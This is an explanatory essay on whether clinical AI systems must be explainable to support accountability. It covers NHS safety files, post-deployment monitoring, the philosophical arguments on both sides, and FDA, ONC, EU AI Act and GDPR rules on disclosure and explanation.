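Britain's National Health Service already requires safety files for health software. One standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers, and another, DCB0160, to the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to control it, and a safety case, which argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, observes that these standards assume predictable software and do not define what evidence an AI system should provide about its reasoning. His Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework would add explanations to the existing files at five points:

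| Stage | What the explanations would contribute |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Summaries over many patients, showing which inputs the model depends on |
| Validation | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical reasoning |
| Clinical evaluation | Evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Release | A record linking known risks to the steps taken to control them |
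| Monitoring after release | Checks on whether the explanations change over time |

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP values from many patients suggested that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team would log this as a hazard, because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. After retraining, the weights looked more balanced and LIME explanations matched what doctors would expect.

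This could have caught the asthma pattern, since a summary showing that asthma lowers risk would prompt someone to ask why. But the simulated example mainly tests plausibility. Gigiu does not report how many sepsis cases the model missed before and after retraining, so the new model may have produced more reassuring explanations without being safer. He does say explanations should support other safety evidence, such as tests of performance and bias, and never replace it.

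Nobody had tried the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it in November 2025. He suggests piloting it in the AI Airlock, a testing programme run by the British medicines and devices regulator, and starting with lower-risk tools such as documentation software.

### Oversight after deployment

A model's performance can change even if nobody modifies the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible causes, including new kinds of patients, new equipment and changes in how staff code diagnoses. It recommends tracking accuracy, results for different groups of patients, missing values and how often clinicians override the model's advice.

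Many hospitals seem to do little to audit their AI systems. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

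Yesil overstates the evidence in concluding that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. A hospital may have oversight that a study doesn't mention, and Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how its studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism. Still, guidance for developers has a similar gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 publications on developing and evaluating decision support, and none suggested involving clinicians in monitoring products already in use.

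Hospitals that want to monitor their systems have little guidance on how to do it. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found the evidence on monitoring methods sparse and varied. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action, and how to audit a model when reliable diagnoses come late or are available for only some patients.

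Explanations might help a hospital spot possible errors before patients' diagnoses are known. If lactate usually ranks first among the model's inputs and drops to fifth in one week, someone can investigate. The cause might be a faulty data feed, or just a change in which patients were on the ward.

Sepsis alerts are particularly hard to monitor because, as in the asthma example, treatment changes the outcome. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or the treatment may have prevented organ failure. The hospital cannot distinguish these cases without a record of both what the doctor did and what happened to the patient.

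## Is explainability necessary for accountability?

A hospital can find serious faults in a model without explaining any of its outputs, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model and the cost-based risk score. Many ethicists still hold that a doctor can't answer for one patient's care unless the advice she relied on came with an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against this view. The papers span six years and show neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

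### The argument for necessity

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A clinician must be able to justify each decision to the people entitled to question it.
2. She can do so only if she knows the reasons behind any advice she relied on.
3. An opaque system gives no reasons for its advice.
4. A clinician who relies on an opaque system therefore can't properly account for her decision.

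Amann and colleagues give one of the fullest defences of the conclusion. They start with a doctor who thinks a patient is well when the system puts him at high risk of sepsis. She can't tell from the system's overall accuracy which of them is right this time. An explanation would let her check whether the inputs behind the score make clinical sense. They fear that without one she may follow the system simply to avoid blame.

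Some defenders of explainability also argue that it matters to patients. A patient who learns afterwards that a recommendation came from an opaque system could reasonably ask for its grounds, and the doctor would have no answer. The patient may also have different priorities from the system. A system built to maximise survival might recommend a treatment that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering would refuse, and he needs to know which outcomes the system prioritises to notice this. Other defenders add that patients need reasons in order to appeal, because a patient who is told only that the system ranked him low has nothing to argue against.

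Amann and colleagues accept that doctors often use treatments based on experience alone, but argue that this does not justify doing without an explanation when one is available. Since methods now exist that reveal at least the main features behind an output, they think developers and doctors have a duty to use them.

### What a justification has to contain

Bovens defines accountability largely as justifying one's conduct, so few people dispute that clinicians must be able to justify their decisions. People disagree about what a justification must include. *Explaining decisions without explainability?* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024) borrows the negligence-law standard of what a similar physician would reasonably have done in the same circumstances.

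In one thought experiment, a tool predicts whether patients are ready to leave hospital and makes the same prediction for two patients. One lives in the city centre and has private insurance. The other lives in a rural area, has too little insurance and tends not to seek care. If the prediction is wrong, the first can easily come back and the second may not. A doctor could reasonably send the first home and keep the second, and could defend both decisions without knowing how the tool works.

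This is a fairly easy case, because the doctor's extra knowledge concerns what would happen after an error, which the tool doesn't predict. The sepsis alert is harder because the doctor is judging the same thing the model predicts, so she needs to know which facts the prediction already includes. For example, the patient may have just had salbutamol, an asthma drug that can raise lactate without any infection. She should give the alert less weight if lactate drove it, but the drug matters much less if blood pressure did.

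This seems to me the best case for explaining individual outputs, but rerunning the model with a normal lactate would give her much the same information. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues oppose a general explainability requirement but suggest letting people request outputs for altered inputs in this way.

We also don't demand a causal account of how human advisers reach their opinions. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that people generally accept the explanations others give after making a decision. When a consultant tells a review meeting why she suspected sepsis, nobody can check whether those reasons caused her suspicion. Her colleagues can still ask whether they were good reasons and question her further.

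### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Critics of the argument mostly dispute its claim that a doctor must know the reasons behind advice. The philosopher Alex John London raised the best-known objection in 2019. As Blackman and Veerapen report, London argues that medicine still knows little about the causes of disease, so doctors routinely rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Lithium, a mood stabiliser, is the usual example.

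London also warns that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

In 2022, McCoy and colleagues made a similar case from evidence-based medicine, which ranks reasoning about mechanisms below statistical evidence. One of their examples is a group of drugs that doctors gave to prevent dangerous heart rhythms after a heart attack. The mechanism made sense, but the drugs increased deaths. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls arguments like theirs consistency arguments because they apply the same standards of evidence to AI as to other medical interventions.

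The analogy with lithium is imperfect because a psychiatrist who prescribes it may not know how it works, but she does know why she chose it for this patient. She can cite the diagnosis, the trials and the patient's age. When an opaque system recommends lithium, the grounds for the choice are missing. One of the papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review makes this objection. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can still compare her patient with the people in the system's training data. That is a good reply if the developer has published a detailed description of those people.

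Laboratory tests are a closer comparison. A doctor knows roughly how a machine measures lactate, but can't explain why it gave a particular reading. Amann and colleagues, who defend explainability, discuss this example and distinguish understanding how a system works in general from understanding one of its outputs. They think general understanding might be enough for some lower-risk uses, without an explanation of each output.

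### Clinical guidelines

Blackman and Veerapen prefer to compare opaque AI with clinical practice guidelines, which also give advice. They report that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors still use them as one consideration among several. They add that doctors often work without explanations. Up to two-thirds of patients never receive a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and doctors make some diagnoses only by ruling out alternatives.

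Doctors can responsibly follow guidelines that rest on weak evidence, but they can read what a guideline says. If it recommends treatment for adults whose lactate is above 4, a doctor can see whether it covers her patient and what would exclude him. She can also find out who sat on the panel and ask them for their reasons. Comparing AI tools to guidelines is therefore a better response to worries about poor evidence than to worries about opacity.

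Blackman and Veerapen argue more persuasively that many arguments for explainability assume that an opaque system makes the decision, or that the doctor has nothing else to rely on. They agree that fairness and fundamental rights are reasons against letting opaque systems decide alone. In decision support, however, the patient can question the doctor, and the doctor can give her own reasons.

A clinician can account for a decision only if she has her own reasons for it. If she gave antibiotics solely because of an AI alert, any challenge to her decision becomes a challenge to the alert.

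### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque system's result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They call this theory computational reliabilism. Under it, if a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, medical staff may trust the dose it gives without being able to follow the calculation.

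Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable:

- Developers have checked its results against known solutions and against data from the world (verification and validation).
- Its results don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model (robustness analysis).
- It and similar systems have a record of successes and failures.
- Experts have examined and endorsed it.

The theory exposes an ambiguity in the argument for necessity. "The reasons behind the advice" can mean the factors that produced the advice, or the reasons for believing it. A doctor might tell the review meeting, "About one in seven of these alerts is right, and a day of antibiotics was less dangerous for him than untreated sepsis." She would have justified her decision without mentioning what produced the score. So she does not have to know what produced it, but she does need some reason to think the advice is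 reliable enough for a patient like hers.

Reliability justifies a belief, but Durán and Jongsma stress that a justified belief doesn't determine what to do. Their example is a system that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction, and an explanation of the model wouldn't settle which risk to take.

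In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They say that reliabilism doesn't require it, but elsewhere in the same paper they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Reliabilism is more useful to critics of explainability if transparency is just one kind of evidence among several.

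### Where reliability falls short

#### Groups and individuals

Validation measures how a system performs across a group, while a doctor treats one person. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases overall, and one in 20 patients with sepsis has a suppressed immune system. The model might catch only 50% of cases in those patients and 82% in the rest. A doctor treating someone with a suppressed immune system couldn't tell this from the overall figure.

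Drug trials have the same weakness. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients, and argue that people who appeal to trials overestimate how precise this kind of evidence is. But separate results for patients with suppressed immune systems would show the doctor that the model misses half of the cases in that group, whereas an explanation of one score wouldn't.

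#### Changing conditions

A system can also stop being reliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that grades the severity of cancer and has learned that patients from one postcode tend to have more serious disease because of a toxic factory there. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still grades these patients as if it were open, and some have surgery they don't need. Aspirin's mechanism, by contrast, stays the same. In a real example from a paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development but couldn't grade many images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

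These are good objections to relying on old test results, but they are mainly reasons to test again. Véliz and colleagues themselves say that only randomised trials would reveal the unnecessary surgery. An explanation might have helped if it had listed the postcode and the doctor had happened to know that the factory had closed.

Cinà and colleagues reply that a system can be both tested and explained. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial, and could help users notice faults that the trial missed. These benefits are a reason to want explanations, but they don't show that accountability requires them.

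#### Decisions that belong to the patient

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that a doctor may sometimes rely on an opaque system simply because it has a good record, but argues that decisions shared between doctor and patient require more than that. Holm illustrates this with an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. When she asks why that would be better for her than the alternatives, the doctor can say only that the system is usually right.

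Durán and Jongsma would blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity, and would have the system present several suitable treatments with their risks. That helps, but Véliz and colleagues warn that the order of the list may still reflect someone's view of how much pain a longer life is worth. The developer could partly address this by stating what the ranking is meant to maximise, without explaining any single output, but the woman's question about her own case would remain unanswered. Holm's argument is therefore strong for treatment choices like hers, but much weaker for an alert that sends a doctor to the bedside.

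Explanations also matter more when patients compete for scarce treatment. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets a limited number of dialysis machines. They oppose a general requirement of explainability, but here they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people should know in advance the rules for allocating treatment.

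### Can post hoc explanations do the job?

Babic and colleagues argue that existing toolkits can't supply an explanation, even if accountability requires one. They describe post hoc explanation as fitting a simple, readable function to the outputs of an opaque model. The fit can't be perfect, or there would be no need for the opaque model, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

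They think this weakens the link with accountability in particular. An inaccurate explanation could mislead an investigator. Modern systems may also contain several opaque components, so the investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

Their description fits LIME better than it fits gradient-based maps, but some of those maps fail tests of faithfulness too.

Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi's team thinks explanations can be useful for examining a model in general but not for judging a single case. Holm describes one of the reasons, an "interpretability gap". A heat map doesn't show what the model found in the highlighted area, so doctors tend to assume it found whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely instead on thorough validation in many different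 populations.

Holm replies that a simplification can still explain. The ideal gas law leaves out a great deal about real gases, but it helps people understand them. Physicists have tested the law and know roughly when it fails, whereas a doctor looking at a SHAP chart has no similar guide to when the chart fails. Holm acknowledges that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

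Cinà and colleagues argue that the interpretability gap is mainly a problem with images. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a doctor knows what glucose or body mass index is and can judge whether it should matter. They are right about the gap, but a list of familiar measurements can still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

If accountability requires an accurate explanation of each decision, and toolkits can't guarantee one, then adding a toolkit to an opaque model isn't enough. People who hold this view of accountability should therefore want hospitals to use a different kind of model.

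### Interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that post hoc explanations necessarily misrepresent the models they describe, and that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

The simplest kind is a scoring system, which gives whole-number points for a few conditions and adds them up. An invented one for sepsis might look like this:

| Condition | Points | Our patient |
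|---|---|---|
| Lactate above 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 2 | 2 |
| More than 21 breaths a minute | 2 | 0 |
| Temperature above 38.3°C | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

A formula turns the total, *s*, into a risk:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.6s - 2.6)}}$$

Five points give a risk of 0.60, above the hospital's threshold of 0.40. If a repeat lactate test is normal, the total drops to two points and the risk to 0.20. The doctor can work this out from a printed card. The calculation involves no choice of comparison group and no random sampling, so an investigator who repeats it a year later will get the same result.

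A scoring system is crude because it gives a lactate of 2.1 as many points as a lactate of 9. Additive models, such as Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, avoid this by giving each input a curve instead of points. Adding terms for pairs of inputs also lets these models represent two abnormalities that are more dangerous together than separately.

#### The cost in accuracy

Patients are worse off with an interpretable model if it misses more cases than an opaque one. Suppose an opaque model catches 85% of sepsis cases and an interpretable one catches 80%, with equally many false alarms. Among 1,000 patients with sepsis, the interpretable model would miss 50 more. London's main objection to requiring interpretable models is that less accurate tests lead to avoidable illness and death.

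Blackman and Veerapen argue that such a requirement can never improve the best achievable performance. If *M* is the set of all possible models and *R* is the set of readable ones, then

$$\max_{m \in R} \text{accuracy}(m) \le \max_{m \in M} \text{accuracy}(m)$$

because every readable model is also in *M*. This is true, but the two sides may be equal, and the inequality concerns the best possible models, which developers don't necessarily find. With limited data, a developer who searches the larger set may choose a model that does worse on new patients. Rudin's defenders claim that this happens, and that some opaque models look powerful only because they fit the test data too closely.

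Blackman and Veerapen argue that developers can guard against a model's reliance on shortcuts by setting aside some data for testing. However, these data often come from the same sources as the training data and contain the same shortcuts, as with the X-ray models for COVID-19.

The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the kind of data. For records with a modest number of meaningful inputs, Babic and colleagues accept that complex models often do little better than simple ones. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting stroke that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods, and Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model did slightly better than the alternatives they tested. These are favourable examples, not a systematic comparison, but they show that a readable model for a task like predicting sepsis need not be less accurate.

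Babic and colleagues expect that requiring simple models would reduce accuracy most for images and genetic sequences. A tumour can appear almost anywhere in a scan, so it makes no sense to award points for a bright pixel at one position. A useful model has to recognise patterns made up of many pixels, which deep networks do well.

Test-set accuracy is also only part of what matters to patients. A slightly less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors were better at spotting its mistakes. Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably help doctors do this, but most tested post hoc explanations, so they are weak evidence about interpretable models.

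#### Misreading a readable model

People can follow every step of a model and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who saw that asthma lowered the risk score in the pneumonia model might conclude that asthma protects patients. London argues that the model was right about deaths under ordinary care, which included intensive care for asthma patients, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. On this view, interpretability may encourage such mistakes, because people who can read a model feel confident using it for untested purposes.

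Points can also mislead. If lactate and bicarbonate carry much the same information, a scoring system may give points for lactate and none for bicarbonate, but that doesn't mean a low bicarbonate is harmless.

Still, these mistakes are easier to correct than an unfaithful explanation. The doctor who misreads the asthma score is looking at the real model, so a colleague can point to the same number and explain what it means.

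### What each position leaves undone

The three positions differ in which of an explanation's four jobs they can do.

| Position | Check the advice | Justify the decision | Contest the decision | Reconstruct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add post hoc explanations to opaque models | Partly: they suggest inputs to check, but may be unfaithful | No: they describe the model's behaviour | Partly: they can expose a wrong input, but may leave out others | Partly: they suggest what to test, but can mislead |
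| Rely on validated opaque models | No: error rates don't show whether this output is wrong | Largely, if the patient resembles those in the tests | Partly: the patient can challenge the use of the system, but not the grounds for its output | No: validation can reveal a fault without showing its cause |
| Use interpretable models | Largely: the doctor can see how each input counted | Partly: she still needs evidence that the model works | Largely: the patient can see which facts counted | Largely, for the model's part in the error |

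Validation provides evidence that a model's advice is reliable, and an interpretable model also shows how it reached that advice. When the best model is opaque, as it often is for images, a hospital can use validation to justify relying on it but will have more trouble checking, contesting and investigating individual outputs.

Under any of the three positions, doctors still need to record their own reasons for a decision, which McCradden and Stedman consider particularly important when the patient could come to harm.

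## What do law and professional rules require?

Legislators and regulators have mostly avoided the dispute over whether accountability requires explainability. Their rules usually make developers disclose what a system is for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. Only a few rules give anyone a right to an explanation of a single decision, and those rules don't cover most patients whose doctors use AI.

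### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In December 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes which products the agency intends to regulate.

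| To be exempt, software must | An example that passes | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Software that uses a radiologist's written report | Software that measures a nodule on a scan |
| 2. Work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | A single glucose result | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
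| 3. Support a health professional's decision without directing it | A ranked list of arthritis treatments | A program that generates a radiotherapy plan |
| 4. Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | Treatment options for kidney failure, matched to a named guideline | Follow-up options after a mammogram, with no sign of what influenced them |

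The agency applies the third criterion flexibly. It doesn't intend to regulate software for recommending a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker. A tool that predicts heart disease events within the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute this to the fourth criterion, because a doctor with so little time can't properly review the basis for the prediction.

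The fourth criterion gives developers a commercial reason to be open about their products, because they can sell an exempt product without the agency's clearance.

### What clinicians should be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant, how staff should obtain them and how good the data must be
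- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The description of the data should let a clinician judge whether it represents her patients. The study results should show her which groups the algorithm hasn't been tested in and which ones its performance varies widely in. Developers can use a different approach if it still allows independent review, but they can't withhold the basis for a recommendation even if the software is complex or proprietary.

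This is close to what the Dutch clinicians in Mingels and colleagues' study asked for. The agency doesn't ask for feature attributions, saliency maps or any other output of an explainability toolkit. It lists AI among the methods a developer might summarise, so a model doesn't fail the criterion merely because people can't interpret it.

However, the agency expects some information about individual recommendations. It thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. One of the agency's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly stated its purpose, users and patients. The tool still fails because clinicians can't tell which information it took from the record,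 lack details of the development and validation data, and have no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

A short SHAP list seems an easy way to supply those key variables. The agency recommends no test of whether the list accurately reflects how the model works, so a plausible but misleading list might satisfy the agency.

Clinicians can check sources more easily. In another of the agency's examples, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because users can't open the full study reports and the software doesn't identify the studies whose patients were most like the one being treated. A language-model assistant that links each claim to a guideline could do well on this point without revealing how the model works, but it would still have to meet the other criteria.

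### Why sepsis alarms and image analysis stay regulated

The FDA considers the doctor's sepsis alert a medical device, however well the vendor explains it. The alert fails the third criterion because an alarm for a life-threatening condition is a specific diagnostic output, and it fails the fourth because it supports a time-critical decision. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, since they don't have time to consider other information. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alarm has prompted them.

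The FDA's 2022 guidance put the limit on urgent decisions under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that moving the limit to the fourth criterion didn't change the agency's approach, and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. The agency's examples suggest a broad reading, since they include software that predicts hospital admissions for heart failure from daily readings of heart rate and blood oxygen, even though a doctor may have hours to consider such a prediction.

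Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, so it is a device however long a radiologist has to study a saliency map. The exemption can cover a program that summarises the radiologist's written findings, but not if the program also examines the scan.

For alarms and image analysis, American law relies on a regulator to examine the product instead of expecting the clinician to review each output. This fits the argument that a doctor can rely on an opaque system if others have shown that it works. The strength of this approach depends on the evidence the regulator requires, and Lunde found that very few cleared AI devices had been tested in a trial that measured outcomes such as death or readmission.

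### The rise and fall of the American model card

A second set of federal rules applied to AI inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes.

In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required model cards for predictive tools. The rule's definition of such a tool, quoted in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), covered any technology that learns relationships from example data and uses them to support decisions, whatever the level of risk. It included readmission risk scores as well as sepsis alerts.

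According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. They included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. These attributes describe the tool in general, so a doctor could not have learned from them why one patient's score was high.

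The model card requirement lasted less than two years. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. One revision was intended to "fully remove" the model card requirements (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria but still ends the model card requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or undergo certification checks on how they manage risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*).

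#### The government's reasons

The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, lists four reasons ONC gave for it. ONC said that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared. It also said that oversight was inconsistent because other health care technology companies don't have to provide model cards, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers. ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute.

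According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The health department estimates savings of $1.55 billion from all of HTI-5, so the figure doesn't show what the model cards cost.

#### The objections

A large majority of the public comments on model cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that ONC had the wrong reader in mind. A doctor on a night shift has little use for a model card's 31 attributes, but a hospital committee can read them before buying a tool and later compare the tool's performance with what the vendor promised. This seems to me the best objection, because ONC's main evidence concerns clinicians at the point of care.

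In a California Department of Justice inquiry into hospital algorithms, many hospitals said that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from their data without checking whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began in 2022, well before the model card requirement took effect, so it is better evidence of hospitals' need for information than of whether the cards met that need.

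California also cited the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents to its survey rated transparency as important, but people who value transparency may still never open a model card. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. This shows demand for the cards, though ONC's supporters could reply that it also shows hospitals can get them without a federal rule.

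One of California's examples is the risk score that used health-care costs as a proxy for medical need. A model card might have exposed that fault if it had said the score predicted cost, but would have hidden it if it had described the score's purpose as finding patients with complex needs.

ONC suggests that the FDA will oversee these algorithms. The FDA does treat a sepsis alarm as a device, but many tools inside health records fall outside its review. Their developers still have some reason to disclose validation data, because disclosure helps meet the fourth criterion for exemption. However, the FDA doesn't check exempt products before they go on sale. A hospital that wants the old source attributes for such a tool will have to ask for them in its contract.

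### The EU's AI Act

European law has no equivalent exemption for decision support that a clinician can review. The EU's medical device rules generally require an independent body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it is sold. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in such products as high-risk. Its Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients and decisions about who is eligible for public health services.

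Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This qualifier means that a system without that ability could still comply, as long as staff can interpret its output in some other way.

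Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It mentions interpretation tools as an aid but doesn't prescribe any particular kind, so a developer might comply with SHAP charts, a readable model, or good training and clear error rates.

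Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives rights to patients. A person can ask the organisation that used the AI for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, and only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

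| System | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour classifier sold as a medical device | Yes | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Sepsis alert on a surgical ward | Yes | Probably not | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that decides who is eligible for public health care | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

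The EU postponed these dates through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in *The National Law Review*. Patients will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use Article 86, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

The Act also requires hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The logs would help an inquiry that starts promptly, but patients often bring negligence claims years after the event.

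### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some rights to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what companies must tell people about automated decisions, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If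 a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Because the standard includes the word "actually", a toolkit's explanation would not meet it if it misrepresented how the system used the person's data, however plausible it was. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

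The sepsis patient would probably have no such right, since a doctor decided whether to treat him. This would be less clear if she always followed the alert. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same applies to a hospital whose staff routinely follow a risk score. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to make sure that doctors genuinely review AI advice.

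### How an explanation could affect a malpractice case

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the patient's injury. In the United States, the standard is roughly what a reasonable doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, and can reject an expert opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis. Neither test requires the doctor to know how software reached its output.

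An explanation could still help her. If the saved record lists lactate first, the normal result from her repeat test gives her a specific reason for waiting, which is more persuasive than saying that the patient looked well.

The same record could also hurt her. If the list ranked low blood pressure second and she never rechecked it, the patient's lawyer could argue that the list gave her reason to. Explanations create a similar risk for doctors who follow wrong advice. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia from an opaque system might say that she had no way to spot the error, but that would be harder to argue if a heat map on her screen had highlighted a bone instead of the lungs.

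An explanation that misrepresents how a model produced its score could mislead a court as well as the doctor. Suppose a doctor checks a patient's lactate because the tool listed it as a factor, when the score was actually based on the hour of the blood test. She may still have acted reasonably on the information she had, in which case the vendor or the hospital should be held accountable for the misleading explanation.

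#### Evidence from mock juries

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI advice affects how people judge doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a scenario in which a patient came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they accepted a recommendation of standard care. Doctors who rejected a recommendation of unusual care and gave standard care instead gained no similar protection.

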